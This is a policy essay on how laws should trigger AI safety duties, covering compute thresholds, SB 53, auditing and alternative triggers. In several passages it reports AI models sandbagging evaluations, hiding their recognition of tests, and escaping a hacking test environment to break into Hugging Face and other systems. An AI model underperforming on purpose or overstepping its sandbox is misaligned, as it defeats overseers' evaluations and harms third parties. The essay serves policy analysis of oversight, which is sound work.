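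When a model recognizes that it is being tested, the damage depends on what the evaluators want to know. If they are testing how the model behaves, recognition alone can spoil the result, just as a driver who has seen a police car reveals little about how fast they usually drive. If they are testing what the model can do, recognition does harm only if the model also performs worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Bengio and colleagues report that experiments have produced this behavior. Evaluators can make sandbagging harder, though probably not impossible, by training the model on the task and rewarding success.

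A model may also recognise a test without writing that down. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a model's internal representation of being tested from its statements about being tested. Evaluators who only search the model's written reasoning for mentions of tests could therefore undercount how often it recognises them.

Benchmarks can fail to detect unsafe answers. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which fine-tuning models to sound warmer made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores hardly differed from those of more reliable models. In another study, models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers in more than 300,000 real medical conversations. A regulator therefore needs reports from actual use as well as tests before release.

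### Who runs the tests

Governments have set up testing bodies partly because a developer, though it knows its model best, also has the most to lose from a bad result. The American one began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, within the Commerce Department's NIST. In June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Since the autumn of 2026, news reports have called the department's AI centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a test that should help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. Scale, a private company, published the test in October as the first result of its partnership with the centre. Meta, which develops its own frontier models, bought 49 percent of Scale in 2025, so an outside partner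 can also have an interest in the results.

The centre's independence is also in doubt. According to *AP sources* (2026), a November Associated Press story on PBS News, the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. A government that promotes its AI industry may not welcome a test result that delays a release, and officials who report to political staff may find such a result harder to publish.

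Executive Order 14409 concentrates power even further. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors. It recommends adding assessors from federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers' money because their contracts restrict outside work. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The proposal would add time and cost, but it would let a second group of specialists check a classified test without making it public.

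California is trying to build a market of private AI auditors. On 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a status called "independent verification organization" for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria. An auditor may accept market-rate fees from the company it assesses, but the fee can't depend on the result, and the company can't control the conclusions. A companion law, AB 1405, requires a public register of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered people from doing certain audits after that, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

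SB 813 states that no developer has to hire a verification organisation or undergo an audit. Legislators narrowed what an audit covers. An earlier version of the bill had auditors check whether an AI system met minimum requirements for safety and security. The final version has them check the internal controls and processes that a company needs to comply with state law. A developer could pass by following its testing procedure faithfully, even if the test was poor.

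The incentive to volunteer also shrank. One draft would have presumed, in some lawsuits, that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. Under the enacted law, an audit is relevant evidence but does not decide the case. BSA, the software industry's trade group, welcomed amendments in August that removed a proposed state commission and state safety standards, but still called the scheme premature. BSA is right that auditors can't apply standards that don't yet exist, but somebody has to test models before anyone can learn which standards work.

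Demand for these auditors may come from Illinois, which will require yearly audits of large developers from 2028, a year before California's register must open. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a law that trusts companies to design their own safety practices while giving government bodies ways to verify the companies' claims. Most of that verification is currently optional. The report concludes that California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

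### Could a test replace the threshold?

Xinhua reports that OpenAI supported both California bills and called on Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements. Heim and Koessler's objections apply mainly to using capability as the first filter. The first is timing, because a model can't be tested until it exists. Forecasts of particular abilities remain unreliable, so a company wouldn't know before training whether it needed to plan for the law.

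Developers can partly get around this by testing unfinished versions during training. Much recent progress has also come from post-training existing base models, which developers can test before the next round begins. But an operation count is still the best available trigger for security measures during a large new training run.

Cost is a weaker objection than it seems. Running the tests takes little compute, and the expensive part is the specialists' time. A regulator could begin with a cheap automated test and save the specialists for models that do well on it. Suppose that, among the 180 models under the threshold in the earlier example, this test catches half the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 5 percent of the harmless ones. Specialists would then have about 10 more models to examine and would find one of the 2 dangerous models that the threshold missed. Their workload would rise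 by half, whereas examining all 180 would raise it tenfold.

Evaluation results are easier to dispute than compute counts. Small changes in a model's instructions can change its score greatly, and researchers disagree about which benchmark best measures even mathematical ability, so two honest evaluators could put the same model on opposite sides of a legal threshold. Methods of counting operations also differ, but Heim and Koessler think the details matter little when training compute grows fourfold a year. Regulators accept disputed measurements in other fields, as when they approve drugs based on clinical trials. Because successes are better evidence than failures, a law could also take effect after one reproducible success at a dangerous task, and a company could not escape it by citing the times its model had failed.

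The most serious problem with using evaluations as a trigger is that developers can game them. If a high score brings new duties, a developer has a reason to choose weak tests and put little effort into eliciting the model's capabilities. It has a similar reason when testing is only a duty, since a low score may spare it expensive safeguards, but the regulator can still order another test. Under a pure capability trigger, a weak first test could remove that authority. Publishing the test lets developers train their models to pass or fail it. Keeping it secret, as the executive order does, prevents this but makes a wrong result hard to challenge.

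An outside tester would have less incentive to cheat than the developer, but would need access to the model. None of the American state laws gives outsiders a right of access to a closed model below the compute threshold. Anyone can test an open-weight model, but only after the developer has published it and can no longer take it back.

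## What the thresholds caught and missed

How much a compute threshold misses depends on which models fall above and below it. By December 2026, there were nearly four years of model releases to examine, as well as a serious break-in by AI agents.

### Models above 10^25 and 10^26

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model above 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI puts it at about 2 × 10^25, and by June 2025 it had identified more than 30 models over that line. The first above 10^26 was Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, according to the Center for Data Innovation. The Center also cites Epoch's projection of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. On that path the number nearly doubles every year:

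(200 ÷ 30)^(1/3) ≈ 1.9

When President Biden signed his executive order in October 2023, no model on the market had been trained with 10^26 operations. The first one appeared a month after President Trump revoked the order. The order may still have been useful while it was in force, because companies had to report their training plans, and a run on that scale takes months. SB 53 did not take effect until January 2026, so for most of 2025 a company could sell a model above 10^26 without any duties under an American law of this kind.

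All such counts depend on outside estimates for closed models, because most large developers keep their training compute secret. In December 2026, one of these developers gave a reason to think the estimates had been too high.

### Anthropic's disclosure

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on 4 December 2026 that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute the company uses. He said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, and that some took considerably less. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported his statement in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He gave no totals for individual models. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes post-training. Leaving reinforcement learning out of the count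 therefore can't explain the low figure.

A reply in that thread shows how easily an outside estimate can put a model on the wrong side of the line. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about the scale of training runs, had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. That guess assumed 650 billion active parameters (the ones that work on any given token) and 120 training tokens for each. After the disclosure he thought 450 billion and 60 more likely. With the usual formula, the two guesses work out as follows:

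- Before: 6 × (6.5 × 10^11) × (7.8 × 10^13) ≈ 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP
- After: 6 × (4.5 × 10^11) × (2.7 × 10^13) ≈ 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP

Neither set of assumptions is outlandish, but California's definition of a frontier model covers the first version and excludes the second. Anthropic knows which is more accurate, but a regulator without access to its records would also have to guess.

This doesn't exempt Anthropic from SB 53. A company that has trained a single model over the threshold is a frontier developer, and Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for the strongest Claude models to be above 10^26. But several of the Act's duties apply to individual models. Anthropic could release a Claude model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations without the transparency report that the Act requires for a frontier model. It would not have to report a serious incident involving that model either, since the Act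 only encourages reports about smaller foundation models. Anthropic publishes safety reports on its models anyway, so the public has probably lost little so far, but a less forthcoming company with equally efficient training could publish nothing.

This is a failure of the trigger, and it is a bigger problem for Heim and Koessler's defence than the small specialised models that Newsom worried about in 2024. They want to use compute to select the models worth testing, and a model that advances the frontier is worth testing almost by definition, even if the tests find nothing dangerous. Their fallback is that tests on the largest models give warning about smaller ones, but this works only if the larger model comes first, and early enough for the warning to be useful.

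The statement makes Anthropic look good, because it implies that the company trains more efficiently than its rivals, and nobody outside can check it. But McCandlish used it to argue for a rule that would put some burden on Anthropic. IT之家 reports that since June the company has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25, and that it expects this to cover more of its own models than of most competitors'. At least some Claude models must therefore lie between 10^25 and 10^26, where the EU's presumption already applies.

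McCandlish still considers compute an important foundation for AI development, but he objects to judging a model by the size of one training run when much of the recent progress has come from algorithms. He expects this progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research, and he wants regulators to consider what models can do and how much AI is accelerating research.

Users in the LessWrong thread were more worried about treaties than about state laws. One proposal they discuss would publish advances in algorithms because, in theory, inspectors could watch every cluster of chips large enough to exploit them. If a frontier model takes less than 10^26 operations, a secret project needs fewer chips than the proposal's designers assumed. Nesov thinks whether this matters depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require. He guesses that one of Anthropic's strongest models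 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods are about three times as efficient, so copying it would still take about 10^26. Inspectors could still look for projects of that size, though the compute needed falls each year.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two of its models for hacking ability when they escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. One model was already public and the other was unreleased. Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, according to the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a hearing that August. The intrusion reached part of the systems that run Hugging Face's live service, as well as accounts at several other online services.

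OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. Anthropic then reviewed its own security tests and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Meta disclosed a similar escape. California had a law in force on dangerous incidents at frontier AI companies, but none of these events triggered it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

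### Why nobody had to report it

People have given different explanations for why SB 53 did not cover the hack. McCandlish blames reliance on the compute threshold. OpenAI asked California to amend the law to cover models in training or evaluation, which suggests that the problem was the stage of development. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state said that the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold, which concerns how serious an incident has to be. The text of the Act supports the state's explanation best.

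SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" involving one of its frontier models, and it recognises four kinds:

1. Someone gains access to a model's parameters, alters them or copies them without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
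4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

MultiState (2025) summarises the threshold for a catastrophe as injury to at least 50 people or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI lost control of two models, which seems to fit the third kind of incident, but nobody reported a death or an injury.

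The fourth kind requires no injury, and the Assembly's paper leaves it out of its summary of the law. The state evidently did not read the Act as covering the episode. A lawyer could argue that the fourth kind applied, because the models got past OpenAI's controls and the test was meant to measure hacking, not deception. But breaking out of a test environment isn't necessarily a deceptive technique against the developer, and someone would also have to show that the episode revealed a higher risk of catastrophe.

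The explanation about testing is weaker. None of the four definitions requires the developer to have released the model, so an injury caused by a model during a test would be reportable. One of the two models was public in any case. OpenAI has a point about prevention, though, because SB 53 does not expressly require a developer to monitor a model while testing it.

OpenAI has not said how many operations it used to train either model. If both took fewer than 10^26, the duty to report could not have arisen, however bad the damage. That is possible, given how much OpenAI has improved its models through post-training. But McCandlish's remark about Hugging Face doesn't establish it, because he works for a competitor and acknowledges that Anthropic can't see other developers' training data.

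One can check the explanations by changing one feature of the law at a time:

| Change to SB 53 | Would OpenAI have had to report the break-in? |
|---|---|
| Lower the compute threshold to 10^25 | No, because there was no reported injury or huge loss |
| Expressly include models in testing | No, for the same reason |
| Remove the injury and damage conditions | Yes, if at least one of the models took over 10^26 operations |
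| Remove those conditions and lower the threshold to 10^25 | Yes, if at least one took over 10^25 |

The law's duties therefore certainly failed. Its trigger may have failed too, but public information isn't enough to tell. The distinction matters because critics of compute thresholds often cite this incident, yet a law that covered models by their measured hacking ability and kept California's definition of an incident would not have required a report either.

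The definition also fits badly with the legislature's reasons for wanting reports. The Act's findings, in the California Legislature's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), describe timely reporting as a way for the government to respond if dangerous capabilities emerge in frontier models. Two models breaking into another company over several days is strong evidence of such a capability, but under most of the definitions the duty to report begins only after someone is hurt.

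Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the earlier SB 1047, told Pho that Newsom should have signed SB 1047. He is probably right about incident reporting. SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no harm had happened yet. Those incidents included a model acting on its own in ways no user had asked for. But SB 1047 also set its threshold at 10^26 operations and added a cost condition. If OpenAI's two models were below that threshold, SB 1047 might have missed them too.

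### What a report would have changed

OpenAI made the incident public eight days after the last recorded action, sooner than SB 53 would have required. Frontier developers normally have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if a threat is imminent, according to a 2025 California State Assembly analysis of the bill. A report under SB 53 would have gone to the Office of Emergency Services, and the California Legislature exempted such reports from the state's public records law. The public therefore learned more from OpenAI's voluntary announcement than it would have from a confidential filing.

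That depends on the company choosing to disclose the incident, which is a poor basis for policy. Hugging Face had also detected the intrusion itself, so OpenAI could hardly have expected to keep it secret. A developer would have much less reason to disclose a break-in by its models if the victim hadn't noticed it.

Officials might have learned little even from a compulsory report. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that the laws in California, New York and Illinois require developers to report incidents but don't specify what investigation should follow or what evidence a company must keep. Investigators need detailed logs from both the developer and the victim to reconstruct 17,600 actions. If the developer deletes its logs, they may see which systems the models reached but not what instructions the models had or why the models acted.

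### OpenAI's request to California

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against a year earlier. It wanted developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, meaning conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development, so that models can't get around a company's internal controls.

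That definition doesn't require an injury, so it would cover the Hugging Face break-in. But it would not cover a model that tampered with its developer's own systems, even though such a model could interfere with the training of its successor. The cybersecurity rules might make such tampering less likely, but if they failed, nobody outside the developer would hear about it.

In January, Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) had already identified missing duties of this kind. It described SB 53 as requiring transparency and incident reporting but lacking substantive safety mandates. The gaps it listed included real-time monitoring, compulsory red-teaming and a way to shut a model down. Seven months later, OpenAI was asking for real-time monitoring.

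Constantin calls OpenAI the first major AI laboratory to seek changes to the law, but McCandlish says Anthropic had been recommending a lower threshold since June. OpenAI's proposal concerns frontier models, so it would not cover a dangerous model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations unless the definition of a frontier model also changed. Anthropic's proposal would cover that model but, on its own, would still not require companies to report a break-in that injured no one.

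Some observers doubt OpenAI's motives. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports one expert's view that the request for more regulation could protect OpenAI's lead by creating an obstacle for competitors. Monitoring is expensive. OpenAI says its stronger security took substantial engineering work and compute, and delayed its research. Darren Kimura, a chief executive interviewed for the article, said competitors may not be able to absorb such costs as easily.

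The objection is somewhat persuasive for a well-funded laboratory that trains one very large model and has little revenue. It is weaker for the thousands of companies that never use anywhere near 10^26 operations to train a model, because a rule about frontier models would not apply to them. Whether the duty is a good one also doesn't depend on the motive behind it. If monitoring would have stopped the models on the first day, Hugging Face would have benefited regardless of what OpenAI hoped to gain.

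### California's suit and its own diagnosis

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). The state can argue that harm was foreseeable without a count of operations, so a suit can cover conduct that fell outside SB 53's definition of an incident. But a suit is slow, comes after the damage, and requires the state to find out what happened. In this case, the state knew because OpenAI had publicly disclosed the incident.

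Newsom had already ordered a review on 18 September, in an executive order that gave state agencies until mid-November to recommend changes, including wider incident reporting (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). In response, the state's Government Operations Agency wrote *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* in consultation with four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced it on 18 November, citing dozens of recent cases in which models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

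The recommendations show that the state now thinks SB 53's duties are too weak. Companies write their own safety standards, independent checks are optional, too few incidents are reportable, and the state can't order a shutdown in an emergency. The report also addresses the trigger by recommending mandatory baseline standards for all AI companies. Taken literally, that would end the exemption for models below 10^26, although the announcement doesn't explain how the standards would apply to a small firm. The recommendations differ greatly from Newsom's position in 2025, when he signed the lighter law.

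### Covered models that pose little risk

A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. The Center for Data Innovation says this imposes a "compliance tax", because developers have to prepare risk frameworks, undergo audits and file reports for models that pose nothing close to a catastrophic risk. The Center adds that a category meant for a handful of exceptional systems no longer serves its purpose if it grows to a couple of hundred.

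The EU's presumption of systemic risk applies to Llama 3.1 405B but not to OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which was released about a year later and trained with roughly an eighth of the compute. Yet gpt-oss-120b scored higher on graduate-level science questions. OpenAI reports a score of about 80 percent, while Meta reported about 51 percent for Llama. Longer reasoning accounts for some of that gap, and the questions don't measure how dangerous a model is.

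The burden depends on the duties, which are fairly light in California. A large developer writes one framework for the whole company, so 200 covered models would mean far fewer than 200 frameworks. Each new frontier model also needs a transparency report, which adds little to the cost of a training run above 10^26 operations. The complaint is more serious in the EU, where a run can cost a tenth as much and still require the developer to evaluate and secure the model. Developers there can try to rebut the presumption, though, while the American state laws offer no such procedure.

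McCandlish's disclosure makes Epoch's projection less certain. If other developers learn to train as efficiently as Anthropic says it does, fewer models may cross 10^26 than Epoch expected. More of the best models would then fall below the threshold, and a larger share of those above it would come from developers who use chips wastefully, even though waste is no reason to regulate a model more strictly.

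### What covered companies had to do

The thresholds produced some of what their supporters wanted. Since January 2026, large developers in California have had to publish a safety framework and follow it. Many already had one, including all 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues scored in December 2025, but the attorney general can now seek a penalty if a company doesn't follow its framework.

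Frameworks can make a difference. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that a few weeks after the break-in, OpenAI concluded that its unreleased model Astra had reached a critical level of hacking ability, and paused some of the work on Astra until it had stronger controls. But OpenAI had set such levels for itself long before SB 53, and the publicity over Hugging Face must have influenced the decision too, so it is hard to say how much the law added.

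The law also created a way for companies and members of the public to report potential critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, according to the Governor of California (2025), so Hugging Face could have contacted the office itself. The law's whistleblower protections could also reveal incidents that a company would prefer to keep quiet.

Of the thresholds' benefits, advance notice depends most on counting the operations used in training. In the EU, developers can be required to notify the Commission before training ends. California gets a different kind of warning, through confidential summaries on the internal use of models. Those summaries may have mentioned the danger of models escaping from tests, but they are also exempt from public records law.

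*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53, judges the law partly by the evidence it produces, and treats it as a first step that lets legislators learn about the risks before they commit to stricter rules. By that measure the frameworks have been useful, since outsiders can compare them and find what is missing. Incident reporting under the law has been less useful, because what the public knows about the most informative incidents of 2026 came from the companies and their victims. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised summaries of critical safety incidents, but on the state's reading of the law, the break-in at Hugging Face does not belong in them.

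## What a law could attach to instead

Anthropic's disclosure suggests that a threshold of 10^26 operations can miss models that advance the frontier. That is a reason to replace the threshold only if another trigger would work better. Each alternative can be judged by how closely it tracks risk, whether a company can know beforehand that the law will cover it, whether an outsider can check this, whom it burdens, and what it still misses.

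Four invented companies make the answers easier to compare. All are based in California.

| Company | Largest training run | Revenue last year | AI spending over three years | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large laboratory | 8 × 10^25 | $8 billion | $20 billion | An efficient model that is better at hacking than any rival |
| Distiller | 10^24, including the open-weight base | $4 million | $10 million | A small model, trained on a stronger one's answers, that can write working attacks |
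| Agent firm | None | $700 million | $150 million | Teams of agents, built on a rented model, that break into networks to test them |
| Bank | 2 × 10^26 | $30 billion | $600 million | A general-purpose assistant that is worse than free ones |

### A lower compute threshold

Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers since June 2026, and by October it had drafted a bill. Under the confidential draft, which Politico obtained, the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The operation count would therefore determine whether the law covered a model, and a judgement about harm would determine whether officials could block it. Heim and Koessler recommend using compute and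 harm in much the same way.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked the draft on 17 October. In a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he said some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November he added that the proposed threshold of 10^25 operations is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 for leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He argued that small developers would struggle with costs that rich laboratories can absorb.

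The factor of a hundred is too high for at least one leading laboratory. Four days after Sacks spoke, McCandlish said that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26, which is less than ten times 10^25. Sacks may still be right about the largest runs elsewhere. If so, frontier companies differ more than tenfold in the compute they use, and any single threshold will be much closer to some of them than to others.

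Sacks has a stronger case on cost. At Heim and Koessler's optimistic prices, 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in chip time, which a well-funded start-up can afford. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028.

But Anthropic says it wants the lower threshold for large developers, which would exempt most start-ups whatever they train. Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, from 2025, also exempted start-ups, and combined compute with cost, test results, revenue and research spending. Much depends on how the size test ages. If it stayed at California's $500 million, a start-up with $50 million in revenue that tripled every year would pass it in just over two years:

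log(10) ÷ log(3) ≈ 2.1

By then it would have half a billion dollars a year and could afford to test its models. Sacks's objection is serious if a threshold of 10^25 applies to everyone, but much weaker if the threshold comes with a working size test.

Any fixed compute threshold also goes out of date. Dean Ball, a policy writer who has since joined OpenAI, argued in late 2024 that raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because one high enough to spare small companies misses small models that have caught up with older large ones (*Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, Hyperdimensional). Ball says models with 8 billion parameters matched the original GPT-4 on key benchmarks within 18 months.

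A threshold could instead move with the frontier, for example by covering any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. This might keep the number of covered models fairly steady. But the compute used in the largest runs grows about fivefold a year, while the compute needed for a given ability falls perhaps threefold. Suppose the minimum compute needed to train a model that can help with a biological weapon equals the threshold today. A year later, that minimum would be 15 times below the threshold (5 × 3). A moving threshold would still cover the most advanced models, but dangerous models could fall below it sooner than they would fall below a fixed one.

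A threshold of 10^25 would cover the large laboratory but not the distiller or the agent firm.

### Measured capability

The Center for Data Innovation sees no strong technical basis for the existing compute thresholds. It wants Congress to direct the Commerce Department's AI centre to consult industry, write a definition based on the capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk, and keep it updated. Two equally capable models would then face the same rules, however their developers had trained them.

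Capability tracks risk more closely than any other trigger here, but a company can't test a model's capability before the model exists, and it may have reasons to do badly on the test. Lawmakers also have to decide whether "capable" means capable of some particular harm or more capable than other models. The Center wants the category to stay small, and praises the EU for defining high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. But if 200 models could help someone make a nerve agent, a category limited to the leading few would leave out most of them.

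That result is defensible because, if 199 such models exist and some are free to download, the 200th gives a poisoner very little extra help. The argument is weaker for a model that acts against instructions, because any of the 200 could break out of a test and into somebody's network.

The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (Oldham, 2026), a proposed ballot initiative, shows how a capability trigger might look in law. Under it, a state commission would define a capability threshold and publish its tests before applying them to any company. Alexander Oldham filed this version, Initiative 25-0034A1, with the state's attorney general in January 2026, and it has not become law.

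Until the commission wrote its own definition, a system would meet the threshold in any of three ways:

- its training took more than 10^26 operations
- it could pass licensing exams in at least three of five professions, including law and medicine
- it could work on complex tasks for more than 48 hours without a person stepping in

The exams suit one of the initiative's aims, because the initiative treats job losses as a harm that AI companies should pay for. But they are poor evidence of whether a model can hack, and they would probably cover many models that a catastrophic-risk law doesn't need to cover. A trigger based on capability can cover only the risks that its drafters chose to test.

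The initiative would also require notice or approval when a company makes its systems materially riskier. The interim criteria include using 50 percent more compute than it used for its most capable earlier system, gaining five million Californian users within six months, letting a system run for over 24 hours without a human check, and weakening its safeguards. An operation count would not detect most of these changes.

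One criterion was out of date before Oldham filed it. It applies when a system improves by 20 percent or more on benchmarks such as MMLU, a test of general knowledge. If that means a fifth more than the old score, no model that already scores above 83.3 percent can meet the criterion, because its new score would have to exceed 100 percent. GPT-4 had already scored higher than 83.3 percent in 2023. The commission could replace the benchmark, which is a good argument for leaving such details to a regulator.

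### The company

Ball conceded in 2024 that a compute threshold was a reasonable approximation for the models that the four largest companies would train over the next couple of years. If those companies are the target, a law can define them directly. Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for such entity-based rules in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. They would regulate the large developer as an organisation, with its research spending as one possible trigger, because much of the risk depends on how it generally trains, guards and uses its models. Bank supervisors similarly look at the whole bank rather than approving each loan.

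A rule based on a company's revenue or spending would still cover a large laboratory if a better training method cut the cost of its next model, or if it kept the model internal. Companies know their own revenue and spending, and accountants already check both. The rule also burdens only companies that can afford it. But it covers everything a rich company does, including harmless models, and it misses a small developer that distills another company's model.

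Revenue measures what customers pay a company, and legislators can change a revenue test under pressure as easily as any other. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general update the definition of a large developer, according to the California State Assembly. By September 2025, legislators had removed that power and raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025).

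Research spending is a better guide to who might build a dangerous model, because frontier training is expensive even for a company with no customers. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, from the U.S. House of Representatives, counts money spent on developing, training, modifying, securing and evaluating AI over the previous 36 months. The total is recalculated every month, so a company would know long in advance that it was approaching the $1 billion threshold. Because security and evaluation count, spending more on safety would bring a company to the threshold slightly sooner, but the effect is small at that scale. Deciding what counts as AI is harder, because a carmaker could spend a billion dollars on driver assistance without building anything that could help with a weapon.

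The July text uses spending only to sort companies that have already passed the compute threshold. The large laboratory has spent $20 billion in three years and would still have no duties under the bill. Legislators could fix this by covering any company that meets the spending test, even if it hasn't passed the compute threshold.

The July text also gives the regulator conflicting instructions. The Under Secretary must set each threshold to cover all the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and no others, but may raise the thresholds and not lower them. But the bill also creates a public registry, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, so outsiders could see which large developers had filed.

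Trahan has since revised the bill, and the new version no longer overrides stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). It would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with an evaluation regime and give the government power to block dangerous models, but it would not set binding federal safety standards. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the July bill, had not formally joined the new one by 4 December, but Trahan said they were still talking.

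Oldham's initiative has a broader test of a company's size. A company must meet at least two of these six conditions:

- a valuation above $10 billion, if AI is a substantial part of its value or operations
- more than $1 billion raised for AI development
- more than $500 million a year spent on AI research and development
- more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI-enabled products
- a training run above 10^26 operations
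- more than 500 employees working on AI

It must also control a system that meets the capability threshold, and either do most of its frontier research in California or have at least 100 people working on frontier AI there. The state's Legislative Analyst's Office notes that AI companies vary widely in size, structure and the scale of their systems, and a list of alternative conditions suits that variety better than a single number. A laboratory that had raised $2 billion and spent $600 million a year on research would meet two of the conditions without selling anything or passing 10^26 operations.

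The conditions about California are easier to escape, since a company could move its researchers to another state. The initiative also no longer covers a model once its developer has released the weights under a fully open licence, although the decision to release them would need an assessment first.

### The use

Some laws apply to what people do with a model, regardless of how it was made. The Center for Data Innovation gives examples from Colorado, Illinois and California that cover matters such as automated decisions and discrimination. It treats them as a separate layer because frontier laws are meant to address mass casualties and billion-dollar damage. The bank's assistant could never help anyone build a weapon, but if it recommends which customers should get a loan, it may treat some of them unfairly. A rule on lending decisions would apply whether training the assistant took 10^26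 operations or 10^20.

Under a rule about use, a company knows in advance which requirements apply because it chooses its market, and the people affected can complain. Such a rule can also apply to the agent firm, which has not trained a model. For example, a legislature could require anyone who sells automated break-in tools to identify their customers and get the network owner's consent. The company that designed the agents would then be responsible for complying.

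Rules on use do little about criminals, who don't register their use of a model, or about a laboratory that sells nothing and uses its best model for research. Such rules can also give companies duties they can't carry out. A clinic can check the advice it gets from a rented model, but it can't retrain the model.

A law could also use the number of users as a trigger. Ball's draft federal statute sets a threshold of monthly active users and leaves states their authority over uses and deployments. User numbers are a reasonable guide to the risk of rare failures that become common at scale, but a poor guide to the risk of a single attack using a model that only ten people have.

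### How a company divides its compute

To track the research compute that a training threshold ignores, Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies publish how they divide their compute. Their method has four steps:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the chip-hours used, the person or agent that started it, and the model or data involved.
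2. It converts different chips to a common unit, estimates how much capacity is idle, and sorts the jobs by whether they help to make models more capable.
3. It publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of some randomly chosen projects.
4. An outside auditor verifies the figures.

In one illustration, a company that is not slowing down uses 66 percent of its compute to make models more capable. A company that has agreed to slow down uses 20 percent of its compute for that purpose and 51 percent to serve customers. The second company would still earn money from its chips, so this kind of slowdown would cost it less than switching them off.

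One can estimate the effect with Ryan Greenblatt's production function, which gives research compute a weight of 0.45. Going from 66 to 20 percent cuts research compute by a factor of 3.3. If labour stays the same, research slows to 3.3^−0.45, or about 58 percent, of its old pace. If AI agents do nearly all the research and their compute shrinks by the same factor, the pace falls to about 30 percent.

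A limit on the share doesn't limit the total, though. The world's raw AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If a company's chips grew that fast, 20 percent of the new total would equal its old research compute after about 15 months:

log(3.3) ÷ log(2.6) ≈ 1.25 years

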